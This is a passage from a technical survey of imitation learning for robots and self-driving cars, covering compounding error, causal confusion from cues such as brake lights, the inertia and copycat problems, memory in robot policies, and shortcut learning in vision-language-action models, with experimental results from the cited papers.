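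Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result for systems that are unstable when left alone, such as a robot balancing on two legs. In some tasks with enough dimensions, the error over the task grows as 2ᵀεₙ until it reaches a ceiling, whatever kind of policy the learner uses. Avoiding this growth requires changing what the demonstrations contain or letting the learner interact with the system or the teacher.

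### Policies and data that avoid exponential growth

In the stable case, the result assumes a policy that is smooth, depends only on the current state and has either no randomness or the same randomness in every state. Dropping any of these restrictions is enough to escape from the paper's construction. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional system:

xₜ₊₁ = ±ρxₜ + uₜ

Here ρ is known and greater than 1, so a displacement grows unless the policy cancels it. The learner doesn't know whether the sign is plus or minus. A smooth policy has the same problem as before. A policy that keeps track of time can correct for a plus sign on one step and a minus sign on the next. Correcting for the wrong sign multiplies the displacement by 2ρ, but correcting for the right one reduces it to zero, where it stays.

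A policy can also flip a coin at each step to decide which sign to assume. After ten flips, the chance that every guess was wrong is only 1 in 1,024. The displacement can become very large in those rare runs, but the penalty for each step is capped, so they add little to the average. Adding the same random jitter in every state doesn't help, because jitter doesn't correct a displacement. A deterministic policy can instead switch abruptly between the two assumptions as the displacement crosses certain thresholds.

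Some popular methods for controlling robots also involve randomness or depend on past observations. Diffusion Policy samples actions from a distribution that can vary from state to state. In action chunking, a policy commits to several actions at once, so its current action depends on what it observed some steps earlier.

Simchowitz and colleagues tested both in a four-dimensional version of their hard system. They trained policies on 8,192 demonstrations, ran them for up to 32 steps from 80 starting points and measured how far they drifted in a direction where the teacher stays at zero. Plain behavior cloning got worse at the task as its error on demonstrations held out of training fell. Diffusion Policy did better, and executing four or eight actions at a time improved it further and kept the drift from growing exponentially. But random actions beat every trained policy. The system returns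 to zero unless a policy interferes, so the experiment supports the mechanism in the proof but doesn't show how common the problem is in real robots.

Plain behavior cloning also avoids exponential error growth when the teacher's states are spread out in every direction, even in systems that are unstable without the teacher. This spread gives the learner examples of what to do when it is slightly off course. A careful teacher rarely provides such examples, so engineers have looked for ways to create them.

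### Shifted camera views in ALVINN

One of the oldest solutions comes from ALVINN, a neural network that steered a modified Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, explains that a person who drives down the middle of the road never demonstrates how to get back there. The network will stray when it drives, and it will then need that skill.

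Pomerleau solved this by creating the missing views in software. The system shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, showing the road as if the van were up to 1.25 meters to one side and turned by up to 6 degrees. It then adjusted the steering direction for each new image so that the van would return to the point the driver had been aiming for, a fixed distance ahead.

Training on a long straight road could also make the network lose its ability to take curves. Pomerleau therefore kept a buffer of 200 examples. In each cycle, he replaced 15 of them with the latest image and its 14 altered copies, removing old examples with steering directions similar to the new ones. The network needed about 50 cycles, or five minutes of a person driving at about 4 miles per hour. It could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's maximum speed, including on parts of the road that were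 not in its training images.

Later systems used extra cameras for the same purpose. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) explains that cameras to the left and right of the central one record the view it would have if the car drifted, and that the system is trained to respond to these images by steering back toward the center of the lane.

This works because simple geometry gives the right correction on a road, so nobody has to demonstrate it. Robot manipulation is harder. If a badly aligned grasp leaves a cup tilted in the gripper, shifting an old image won't show what the tilted cup looks like, and there is no simple formula for straightening it.

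### Adding noise while the teacher works

Another solution is to disturb the robot during the demonstration and record how the teacher recovers. DART, a method from 2017, adds noise to the teacher's actions and adjusts that noise based on the learned policy's errors, which requires repeated rounds of collecting data and training.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that a single round with plain random noise can be enough. At each step of a noisy demonstration, the robot executes u + σz, where u is the teacher's action, z is random noise and σ sets the size of the noise. The recording stores only u, so the learner sees the disturbed situations but never copies the disturbances. The researchers mix these demonstrations with undisturbed ones, because noise alone shifts the data away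 from the teacher's normal path.

Random noise can prepare a robot for its policy's specific mistakes because both affect the robot through its actions. The noise therefore tends to push the robot where the mistakes would, and furthest in the directions in which small errors grow fastest. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the system is smooth and the teacher can recover from small disturbances, the learner's total squared deviation is at most proportional to T times its squared error on the mixed demonstrations. This bound holds even in unstable systems, where no algorithm learning from ordinary demonstrations alone could avoid exponential growth in error.

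Zhang and colleagues tested the method in simulation. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, it performed about as well as DAgger and DART, which both collect data over several rounds. On Humanoid, those two methods sometimes did worse, which the researchers attribute to poor early policies and to DART shaping its noise too aggressively. With noise of about 0.4 on an action scale from −1 to 1, policies improved when trained on the clean actions but failed badly when trained on the noisy ones.

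These results qualify Bagnell's conclusion that nobody can learn to drive just by watching someone else. Watching may be enough if the driver being watched is repeatedly knocked off course. However, the teacher in these experiments was another trained policy, which gives an exact action at every step, even when disturbed. A person steering a robot remotely would need time to react, and might spill whatever the robot was carrying. In kinesthetic teaching, there are no robot commands to add noise to, so the robot's motors would have to push against the teacher's hand. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that uniform noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous tasks.

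### Committing to several actions at once

Action chunking requires no change to the demonstrations. It gets a policy past the points where the teacher paused, and Zhang and colleagues show that it also limits compounding error when the system is stable by itself.

The two-systems example shows why. The danger there came from a learner repeatedly reacting to a displacement in the wrong way. The learner doesn't react while it executes a chunk, so the system's own stability has time to shrink the displacement. Suppose, as a simplification, that a bad reaction can multiply a displacement by five and that the displacement then shrinks by 10% per step. After 16 steps it is 5 × 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.93 times its original size, so each chunk leaves it smaller. If the reaction were ten times worse, the chunk would need only about 22 more steps. Zhang and colleagues prove that the necessary chunk length grows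 only logarithmically with how bad the reaction is. With long enough chunks, the learner's total deviation is at most a constant times its error on the demonstrations, and the constant doesn't depend on the length of the task.

They tested this in a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. The teacher was deterministic and the policies observed the full state, so neither pauses nor hidden information could explain a benefit. Executing slightly longer chunks still raised the success rate greatly. Predicting a long sequence but executing only its first part helped much less, which suggests that the benefit comes mostly from ignoring new observations for a while. This fits the 2026 finding, described earlier, that dependence on the past explains little of why chunking helps.

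Stability is essential for chunking. Many robot arms are stable because the policy only chooses where the gripper should go, and a fast low-level controller moves it there and resists disturbances. HalfCheetah has no such controller, and chunking failed badly on it. Longer chunks have a drawback even on a stable arm. If a robot executes a full second of actions without new observations and the cup slips at the start, the robot may carry on as though it were still holding the cup.

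### What compounding error has to do with goals

Compounding error by itself causes malfunctions. The racing model drove off the road because its steering got worse the further it strayed, and nothing suggests that it would have found a way around a barrier to leave the road. One way to check for compounding error is to stop a failing robot, return it to a situation from the recordings and let it continue. If it then finishes the task, it probably failed because it had drifted. The arm that reaches beside the bowl would fail this check. It goes wrong on its first reach, and only because someone moved the bowl.

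But drift does determine which of a policy's other tendencies affect its behavior. Once the policy leaves the teacher's path, the recordings don't determine what it does. In the two-systems example, the number *a* could take almost any value without affecting the learner's score on the demonstrations. A large model that has already learned other tasks may use a competent routine that suits the new situation but not the teacher's purpose. An observer who saw only the end of such a run might reasonably suspect that the model had learned the wrong goal.

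The driving network ALVINN shows why learning to recover from errors doesn't stop a network from relying on the wrong cue. Pomerleau trained it on a dirt road that was hard to distinguish from its surroundings but had a clear ditch along the right-hand side. The network drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other, when the ditch was on its left. Pomerleau examined its internal units and found that it had learned to steer mainly by the position of the ditch. The shifted images could teach it to return to the middle of the road but not to ignore the ditch, because the ditch was on the right in those images too.

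The same is true of noise and chunking, which can make an arm better at reaching the spot beside the bowl but don't teach it to go to the cup instead. They may even make a wrong goal slightly more likely, because they help a policy recover from disturbances, and Langosco and colleagues named robust skills as one of the preconditions for goal misgeneralization. The methods are still worth using, but a lower failure rate is weak evidence that a policy has learned the right task.

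## Policies that act on the wrong cue

Unlike the ditch that ALVINN learned to steer by, some misleading cues appear only because the teacher has just acted. Nearly every demonstration contains such cues. The best-known example is a thought experiment in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings of the road and dashboard, but the dashboard is covered in one network's images. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both networks predict the driver's actions accurately, but only the one that can't see the dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

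Training doesn't catch this mistake because the wrong rule is right in almost every recorded frame. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes ten times for ten frames each. The brake light comes on one frame after the driver presses the pedal and goes off one frame after the driver releases it. The rule "brake if the light is on" is therefore wrong in two frames per stop, or 20 of the 1,000, which makes it 98% accurate. But a car that followed this rule would never brake on its own, because the light can't come on until the car brakes. If someone else pressed the pedal for a moment, the light would come on and the car would never release the brake.

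This is a misplaced habit by the obstacle criterion. The network can brake competently but brakes at the wrong times. If a mechanic removed the bulb, the car would stop braking, and there is no reason to expect it to look for another way to turn the light on.

### Observing a cue and setting it

The problem is easier to see in a causal graph, whose arrows run from causes to effects. Let Z be the observation and action at the previous instant, X₁ to Xₙ the parts of the current observation, and A the teacher's current action. Arrows run from Z to every part of the observation, because the recent past determines what the camera sees now. Only the parts that the teacher responds to have arrows to A, so the pedestrian has one and the light doesn't.

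The light still predicts braking, because a pedestrian who made the driver brake a moment ago is usually still in the road. In the graph, the connection runs backward from the light to Z and then forward through the pedestrian to A:

light ← Z → pedestrian → A

Behavior cloning estimates P(A | X), the probability of the teacher's action given what the camera happened to show. A policy that will act for itself needs P(A | do(X)), the probability of the teacher's action if someone had set the observation by hand. Setting something by hand removes the arrows that lead into it, so the light would no longer carry any information about the previous instant. In the invented recording,

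- P(brake | light on) = 90/100 = 0.9
- P(brake | light off) = 10/900 ≈ 0.01
- P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake | do(light off)) = 0.1

If an experimenter switched the light on in randomly chosen frames, the driver would ignore it and still brake 10% of the time. If the experimenter pushed a dummy into the road, the driver would brake. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a learner that correctly predicts the teacher's response to every such intervention must have identified exactly the features the teacher responds to.

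### Adding the previous action to the input

To test this, de Haan and colleagues also gave the policy the teacher's previous action in five simulated tasks. The tasks were MountainCar, in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley; Hopper, in which the policy controls a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, they printed the previous action as a small number in the corner of the screen. The teachers were policies trained by reinforcement learning.

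Extra information can make a policy perform worse. Policies without the extra input approached the teacher's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action predicted the teacher's moves better in recordings it hadn't trained on, but it played worse.

In the paper's preprint, de Haan and colleagues list the rewards for the Atari games, which the published version shows only as plots:

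| Reward | Pong | Enduro | UpNDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous action hidden | 15.0 | 39.5 | 80.9 |
| Previous action visible | −4.0 | 30.5 | 24.8 |
| Visible, after the search described below | 11.6 | 32.4 | 66.3 |

In Pong, where the reward is points won minus points lost, a single digit on the screen turned a policy that usually won into one that usually lost.

These experiments planted the misleading cue on purpose. De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from a more natural setting, a 2019 study by Wang and colleagues that trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy also received the car's own recent path, and the other didn't. The policy with this history predicted held-out recordings better, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better), but it drove worse. It covered 46% less distance, needed 2.94 interventions against 1.30 and had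 6.49 collisions against 3.38, although the collision counts varied a lot. Wang and colleagues had also disturbed the teacher during the demonstrations, much as DART does, so examples of recovery did not remove the problem.

A developer who chose between these two policies by their error on held-out recordings would choose the policy that drives worse. The teacher also made the held-out recordings, so they contain the same misleading cue. A better check is to hide a suspicious input, retrain and compare how the policies drive.

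### Searching for the features the teacher uses

When de Haan and colleagues tried one standard statistical test on MountainCar, it could not pick out the misleading cue from the recordings alone. The test keeps a feature only if it adds information about the teacher's action once the previous instant is known. The teacher in MountainCar responds to two features, which shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with its action. The previous action, which the teacher ignored, shared 0.654 bits, more than one of the real causes. Once the test took the previous instant into account, all three fell below 0.03 bits, so it would have discarded the real causes along with the false one. The test fails because the car's previous state and action fully determine its current state, so the current state adds no information.

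The missing information therefore has to come from outside the recordings. Their remedy obtains it by experiment:

1. Give each feature an on-off switch, and let G be the list of switch positions. Train one network on the demonstrations while setting the switches at random, so that it learns to act on any subset of the features. Its input is the observation with the switched-off features set to zero, along with G itself.
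2. Choose a setting of the switches, let the policy act for an episode and record the total reward.
3. Fit a simple formula that predicts the reward from the switches, w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ + b. A feature that helps gets a positive weight, and one that misleads gets a negative weight.
4. Choose the next setting at random with probability proportional to e^(w·G), which favors features that have helped so far. Repeat, and finally keep the most probable setting.

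The search is practical because the formula is simple. A Pong screen compressed to 30 numbers has 2³⁰ possible settings, or about a billion, but the formula has only 30 weights and a constant. In the formula, each feature helps or harms independently of the others, which won't always be true.

On MountainCar and Hopper, the search found the correct features within tens of episodes. A check in Pong replaced the features that the search had switched off with random values and redrew the screen. The printed digit changed, but the ball and paddles stayed in place. Randomly hiding inputs that might reveal past actions, a less demanding remedy from earlier driving research, helped on MountainCar and Hopper, but much less than the search did.

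The search needs a reward for each episode, which many robot projects can't provide. But the reward only has to be a total score at the end, and a person watching the robot could supply that.

Alternatively, the algorithm can query the teacher. It runs the policy with various settings of the switches, finds the situations in which the resulting actions differ most, and asks the teacher only about those. It then scores each setting by how closely its actions match the teacher's answers. This closed part of the gap within about 20 queries on MountainCar and about 140 on Hopper. DAgger, which has the teacher label situations that the learner reached, needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. The comparison favors the search, since the researchers had planted a single false cue, which is what the search was built to remove.

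Asking the teacher didn't work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the teacher is an imperfect stand-in for reward. In Pong, for example, a policy can disagree with the teacher many times while the ball is far away without losing a point, but it loses a point if it disagrees once as the ball arrives.

The search also depends on how the system represents what it sees. If a single number mixes the pedestrian with the brake light, no switch can keep one and drop the other. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs in this way, the reward after 20 teacher queries fell from −140 to −165. When the search used rewards instead of queries, the reward fell only from −137 to −145.

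*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same search to a simulated two-armed robot, which had to pick up a red cube with one gripper and pass it to the other. Six other cubes lay on the table in every demonstration, and an ACT policy's success rate dropped sharply when the researchers removed them. Putting switches on the image features made the policy substantially more reliable when the extra cubes were absent. The researchers also prove that the method still works when the features influence one another. The proof doesn't solve the MountainCar problem, though, because a switch still can't split a feature that mixes the red cube with its neighbors.

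Experimenters can also get outside information by choosing how demonstrations begin. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) do this in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, since an experimenter can usually set the system's starting state. In the driving example, this would mean starting some demonstrations with the brake light already on and checking whether the driver's first action changed. Their algorithm then hides the misleading features. It needs no reward and no further questions to the teacher, and under their assumptions it never hides a feature the teacher uses. They applied it to two simple simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm.

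### Stopped cars that stay stopped

A car's own speed can mislead a driving policy as much as a brake light can. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies in the CARLA driving simulator on up to 100 hours of demonstrations from a program that had full information about the traffic. Each policy received a camera image, a navigation command such as "turn left" and the car's current speed. The policy needs the speed because a single image doesn't show it. But some of the trained cars stopped, for instance at a red light, and never started again, which the researchers call the inertia problem.

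Suppose a car waits at a red light for 20 seconds while data is recorded ten times per second, giving 200 rows. The car is stationary in all of them, and the teacher accelerates only in the last, when the light has turned green. The rule "if the speed is zero, stay still" is right in 99.5% of the rows. The rule "if the light is red, stay still" is right in all of them, but to use it the network has to find a few colored pixels in an image, whereas it receives the speed directly as a single number.

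Cowling's frozen robot arm is a similar case, but its observations gave no indication of when to move. The car's camera did capture the light turning green, but the policy relied on something else.

Codevilla and colleagues found that cars got stuck more often when trained on more hours of driving. In an empty town with unfamiliar streets and weather, 4% of episodes ran out of time after training on 10 hours of data, compared with 42% after 100 hours, and the success rate fell from 91% to 55%. They attribute this to the variety in the data growing more slowly than its size, because additional hours mostly repeat the same common behavior.

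More of the same data doesn't always make this habit worse, however. On unfamiliar streets in familiar weather, timeouts fell from 13% to 8% as the data grew, and in the training town they barely changed. The random seed also mattered a great deal. Of two networks that differed only in their seeds, one collided with other cars more often and the other tended to stop when there was no danger.

To remedy this, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image. The part of the network that processes images then has to pick up visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free road ahead or the state of a traffic light, and the policy can use these instead of relying on the measured speed alone. On unfamiliar streets and in unfamiliar weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% in the empty town, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic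 and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

None of this suggests that the cars had a goal of standing still. One could test for such a goal by giving a stuck car a gentle push. If the car had only learned to associate zero speed with waiting, it should drive off once it was rolling, while a car with the goal of staying put should brake.

### Repeating the previous action

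The inertia problem is an example of a more general problem. Engineers often give a policy several recent observations instead of one, because two camera frames show movement that a single frame can't. The same frames also reveal the teacher's last action, which the teacher will usually repeat, so a policy can predict most of the teacher's actions by repeating the last one. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, named this the copycat problem. They expect it wherever the teacher's actions change slowly and recent observations reveal the previous action.

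The example is again a car at a red light. A policy that repeats the previous action mispredicts the driver only at the instant when the driver switches from the brake to the accelerator. When the policy itself drives, it repeats its own previous action, so it keeps braking and never moves off. This comes close to the worst case behind the quadratic bound, since one mistake ruins every later step.

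To find out how often policies copy previous actions, Wen and colleagues trained policies on pairs of consecutive observations in six simulated robot tasks. They also trained a separate small network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. If the policies had learned to respond to their surroundings as the teacher did, they should have been about as predictable as the teacher. They were more predictable in all six tasks. The network's error was about a third as large for the policy as for the teacher in HalfCheetah, and less than a thirtieth as large in Humanoid. The more predictable a policy was compared with the teacher, the less reward it tended to earn.

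The visible failures varied. Some HalfCheetah policies never started moving, which looks like the inertia problem. A walking robot fell over because its right knee stayed straight when it should have bent. That fall is a malfunction by the earlier definition, since the robot achieved nothing. The same tendency to repeat actions can produce either a fall or a competent routine at the wrong time, so the kind of failure doesn't reveal its cause.

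Wen and colleagues' remedy is to train the policy against an opponent. One part of the policy network summarizes the recent observations as a list of numbers e, and another part chooses the next action aₜ from e. The opponent, a separate network, learns to predict the previous action aₜ₋₁ from e. Training rewards the first part when e helps predict aₜ and penalizes it when the opponent predicts aₜ₋₁ correctly.

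The obvious version of this would remove too much. The previous and next actions are usually almost the same, so a summary that said nothing about one would say little about the other. The researchers therefore also give the opponent the next action. Training then tries to maximize

H(aₜ₋₁ | e, aₜ)

which is the uncertainty about the previous action that remains when both the summary and the next action are known. The summary loses only what it says about the previous action beyond what the next action already reveals. This improved performance significantly across their tasks, and it needed no further contact with the teacher or the environment. What it did need was the knowledge that the previous action was the thing to suppress. De Haan and colleagues' search can in principle find a false cue that nobody suspected, although Wen and colleagues point out that its experiments had all used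 the previous action too.

### Robots that need a memory

For years, the simplest way to avoid the copycat problem was to give robots no memory, and most leading robot policies still act on the current observation or a few recent ones. Such policies can't handle tasks such as searching a row of drawers, where the robot has to remember which ones it has already opened.

*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested current methods on four such tasks with a real two-armed robot. In one, the robot had to search six drawers for a key. In another, it had to put exactly two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl and then press a button. The other two were replacing one of two mugs in a coffee machine, and taking apart a stack of three colored pieces and rebuilding it in the original order. All the policies were diffusion policies that predicted 50 actions at a time.

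| Successful attempts | Drawers | Marshmallows | Mugs | Stacking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 11.1% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 14.4% |
| Past images added | 0.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 21.0% | 12.8% |
| Past images, plus predicting past actions | 0.0% | 35.0% | 40.0% | 52.0% | 31.8% |
| Key moments only | 33.3% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 56.0% | 53.6% |

On average, policies given past images did slightly worse than policies with no memory, even though none of these tasks can be done reliably without memory. The memoryless policies failed predictably, opening and closing the same drawer or pressing the button after one handful. On the marshmallow task, a policy with past images sometimes carried an empty gripper to the bowl and opened it, as though it were replaying a demonstration regardless of what was in front of it. This is a form of the copycat problem, though the policy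 was following the order of events in the recordings and not just repeating its last action.

Sobol Mark and colleagues blame a lack of coverage. If a grasp can succeed or fail at ten points in a task, there are 1,024 possible histories, and skilled teachers record very few that contain failures. In a simulated task, the robot had to enter a seven-digit password and keep track of how many buttons it had pressed. To help, the researchers trained the network to output that number. Its count became more accurate on new recordings from the teacher, but its accuracy while the policy was acting fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The network had learned a way of counting that worked only on the teacher's histories.

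This is a warning about remedies that add a second training task, such as Codevilla and colleagues' speed prediction. The added task can steer a network toward the right information, but the network may still get that information from the wrong cues. The table shows the same pattern for predicting past actions. It helped a lot with the mugs and the stack, where the robot's past movements show how far the task has progressed. It didn't help with the drawers, where the arm pulls away in the same way whether the drawer was empty or the grasp failed.

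Predicting long chunks of actions reduced the problem. On the password task, policies trained to predict 10 actions instead of 50 succeeded far less often, though the change barely affected policies that were told how many buttons had been pressed. Even when policies trained to predict 50 actions executed only 10 before taking a new observation, they still did much better than policies trained to predict 10. Much of the benefit therefore came from predicting long chunks, presumably because repeating the last action is a poor way to predict the next 50. By contrast, most of the benefit in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on compounding error came from executing long chunks.

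BPP, short for Big Picture Policies, gives the policy fewer past images. About once a second, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, checks whether an important event has just happened, such as a drawer coming open. The policy receives the current images and the frames in which such events began. A robot that fails ten grasps before succeeding therefore has the same record as one that succeeds on the first try, so its history looks more like the teacher's. However, the vision-language model takes three to five seconds to answer, and it sometimes misclassified an empty gripper as full, after which the robot pressed a button too early.

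More data can also overcome the copycat problem, at least on a task as simple as the mug task. Additional demonstrations at first made the policy that received all the past images worse, but with enough of them it caught up with BPP.

*Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the vision-language model during training instead of deployment. The model marks the important events and objects in the demonstrations, and a smaller network learns to compress the whole history into a summary from which the image patches showing them can be reconstructed. The policy sees only recent summaries and the robot's own position. Across three simulated tasks and one real one, it succeeded in 91.5% of attempts, against 66.8% for a method that selects key frames much as BPP does. A policy that received every past frame never succeeded. The new method took 49 milliseconds per decision, compared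 with about 200 for the fastest version of key-frame selection and 41 for a policy without memory.

Dashora and colleagues also sorted the failures in simulation into errors of memory and errors of control. On a task in which the robot had to lift a bar at its center of mass, 88% of the memoryless policy's failures were memory errors. For policies given key frames or a window of past frames, all of the failures were control errors. On a task that required remembering which drawer held a cube, policies with past frames often went to the correct drawer but narrowly missed the handle, because the extra images had made the robot's movements less accurate. At least on these two tasks, better memory seems to have shifted the failures from choosing the wrong action to carrying out the right one inaccurately.

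Both methods rely on a person to specify what matters. In one of Dashora and colleagues' tasks, the vision-language model had to judge whether the black gripper was above the gray bowl, and whoever chose that question had to know that the point of the task was to count cubes into the bowl. The recordings lack this information, but designers can easily supply it when they know exactly which events the right action depends on.

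### New destinations with the same history

In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) tested more directly whether a self-driving policy pursues a destination or just continues its current motion. They took 3,888 recorded traffic scenes, kept the first second of each unchanged, and gave the car new destinations that it could reach by turning, changing lanes or going straight. This produced about 9,100 new scenes. A planner trained by imitation reached the original destination in 51.0% of the original scenes, but reached the new destination in only 20.6% of the new scenes.

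This is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because the planner didn't know the destination. It proposed six paths based on recent traffic and the map, and the car followed the one that the planner rated most likely. A driver who didn't know the destinations would also miss most of the new ones. When Zhou and colleagues instead had the car follow whichever of the six paths came nearest to the destination, it got there in 30.8% of the scenes and got stuck in 44.7%. This fairer measure suggests that the planner often proposed no suitable path for an unusual turn.

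They then added a controller trained by reinforcement learning, which did receive the destination and earned reward for approaching it. The car reached 49.6% of the new destinations and got stuck in only 1.3% of scenes. But collisions rose from 15.6% to 22.3%, and the car left the road in 26.8% of scenes, up from 8.9%. Some of this increase is probably because cars that used to stand still were now moving. When the penalties for collisions and leaving the road were made five times larger, the car left the road slightly less often than with equal weights, but collisions rose from 23.0% to 27.3%.

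The original planner's preference for common routes is best described as a habit. Showing that it had a goal, such as reaching the far side of the intersection, would require closing the road straight ahead and seeing whether the car went around the block. The controller trained with a reward is more likely to pass that test, because its training strengthened whatever brought the car closer to its destination. Replacing a habit with a goal can therefore get a stuck car moving, but it also makes it more important that the reward describes what people want.

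## Robot models that carry out the wrong task

The driving planner that Zhou and colleagues tested was never given its destination, so it unsurprisingly took the common route. Many newer robots are given their task in writing. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the spoon on the towel", into robot motion. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave that instruction to three such models in a simulator, and all three consistently picked up a coke can instead.

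The researchers attribute this to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an irrelevant feature that happened to predict the right action in training. The misleading features here, unlike the brake light in the earlier driving example, come from how people collect robot data.

### One model, many laboratories' demonstrations

Developers usually start with a vision-language model already trained on images and text, then train it by behavior cloning to produce robot actions. In some designs the same network outputs the actions. In others, such as Physical Intelligence's π0 and its successor π0.5, a separate network called the action expert uses the vision-language model's internal activity to generate the next chunk of movements. Users then fine-tune the model on demonstrations from their particular robot.

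No single laboratory records enough demonstrations for the first stage, so developers pool them. Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection, holds more than a million episodes. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of its sub-datasets and found each far more uniform than ordinary image collections, because a laboratory rarely moves its cameras or changes the room's appearance. Most sub-datasets cover fewer than ten tasks, and only 165 of the collection's 182,158 tasks occur in more than one sub-dataset.

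The spoon task comes from one sub-dataset and the coke task from another. A model can therefore learn to recognize the sub-dataset from the look of the scene and narrow down the task without using the instruction. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify which features the models had learned from the full collection. To test the explanation, they ran a smaller experiment in which they chose the misleading feature themselves.

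### A camera angle in place of an instruction

Researchers put a tissue bag and a snack bag on a table in front of a robot arm and filmed the arm with two cameras. They fine-tuned the robot model π0 on 40 demonstrations. In 20 of them, all seen from the left camera, the instruction was to place the tissue bag on a plate. In the other 20, all seen from the right camera, it was to place the snack bag there. The researchers then swapped the pairings, for example by asking for the snack bag while showing the left camera's view.

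The model succeeded in 20% of these trials. People who watched the videos scored each trial 1 if the robot clearly carried out the wrong task, 0.5 if its behavior was ambiguous, such as reaching for a point between the two bags, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction. The average was 0.6, so the camera angle often overrode the instruction.

The 40 demonstrations fit "fetch the tissue bag when the view is from the left" and "fetch the tissue bag when told to" equally well, as with the two rules about the cup and the bowl. Xing and colleagues suggest that the network tended toward the camera rule because the two views differ much more than the two instructions do, and training picks up large differences first. They show this for a linear model whose weights all start at zero. If the two values of an input are t times as far apart, the first training step changes that input's weight about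 t times as much.

They also derive a measure of how strongly a dataset ties irrelevant features to relevant ones. Let u stand for what should determine the action, such as the object and the instruction, and v for what should not, such as the camera angle. Suppose two sub-datasets of equal size share no values of u or v, and that u and v are independent within each.

1. Knowing v reveals which sub-dataset a demonstration belongs to and nothing else about u. The mutual information I(u, v) is therefore exactly 1 bit.
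2. The entropy of u over the whole collection, H(u), is the average of its entropies within the two sub-datasets, plus 1 bit for which sub-dataset it is. The same holds for v.
3. Normalized mutual information is 2I(u, v)/(H(u) + H(v)). Substituting gives

normalized mutual information = 4/(C + 4)

where C is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets. In the experiment with the two bags, each sub-dataset had one instruction and one camera, so C = 0 and the measure is 1. The camera determined the instruction completely. If each sub-dataset instead had eight equally common objects and eight equally common camera angles, each of the four entropies would be 3 bits. Then C = 12 and the measure falls to 0.25.

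Even after this fall, the camera angle still identifies the sub-dataset perfectly and still provides 1 bit of information about the task. But that bit now only narrows 16 objects down to eight, and the policy has to use the instruction to choose among those. A policy that needs the instruction for most of the choice will probably use it for all of it, though the formula does not guarantee this.

### Variety that helps and variety that hurts

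Overlap removes the shortcut more directly. Xing and colleagues added demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both cameras, and left the other data unchanged. Success on the swapped pairings rose from 0.2 to 0.75, and the score for carrying out the wrong task fell from 0.6 to 0. None of the new demonstrations showed the robot fetching the snack bag in the left view or the tissue bag in the right view. But each view now appeared with two different instructions, so a rule based only on the camera no longer fitted the data. If half the demonstrations from each camera featured the third object, the normalized mutual information would have dropped from 1 to 0.4.

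Artificial images also helped, but less. Using software to generate each demonstration's view from the other camera raised success to 0.55 and lowered the wrong-task score to 0.15.

More varied data can also make performance worse. In a simulated experiment with ten tasks, the researchers increased the number of camera angles from two to ten by giving each task its own angle, and success on new pairings of task and angle fell to zero. The second dataset had more camera angles, but each angle now identified the exact task. If five tasks had shared each of the two original angles, the change would have raised the normalized mutual information between angle and task from about 0.46 to 1.

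Xing and colleagues give a second formula, for sub-datasets that overlap, which sets an upper limit on the normalized mutual information. This limit falls to zero once both sub-datasets contain the same objects and camera angles, which is too optimistic because the formula ignores how often each one occurs. Suppose two laboratories both record cups and bowls from the left and the right. One uses cups in 90% of its demonstrations and, independently, the left camera in 90%, while the other uses each in 10%. The formula gives a limit of zero, but the true value is about 0.32, because a few exceptions in each laboratory don't remove the correlation between camera and object.

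The training data in the *CUPID* bookshelf experiment, described earlier, was unbalanced, with horizontal pulls more common against a white background. Before the data was rebalanced, the policy succeeded in only 44% of tests against white, and it often made a book fall by pulling out the one beneath it. The policy was small and received no language instructions, so the problem doesn't depend on language.

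To find the demonstrations responsible, the method ran the trained policy 25 times and marked each run τ with R(τ) = 1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action in these runs, it estimated how much more likely the action would become if a given demonstration ξ counted slightly more in training. The demonstration's score is

score(ξ) = average over runs of (R(τ)/H) · (sum of ξ's estimated effects on the actions in τ)

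where H is the number of steps in a run. A demonstration scores badly if it mostly encouraged the actions taken in failed runs. Removing the worst-scoring demonstrations raised success from 44% to 84%, which with 25 test runs per policy is a change from 11 successes to 21.

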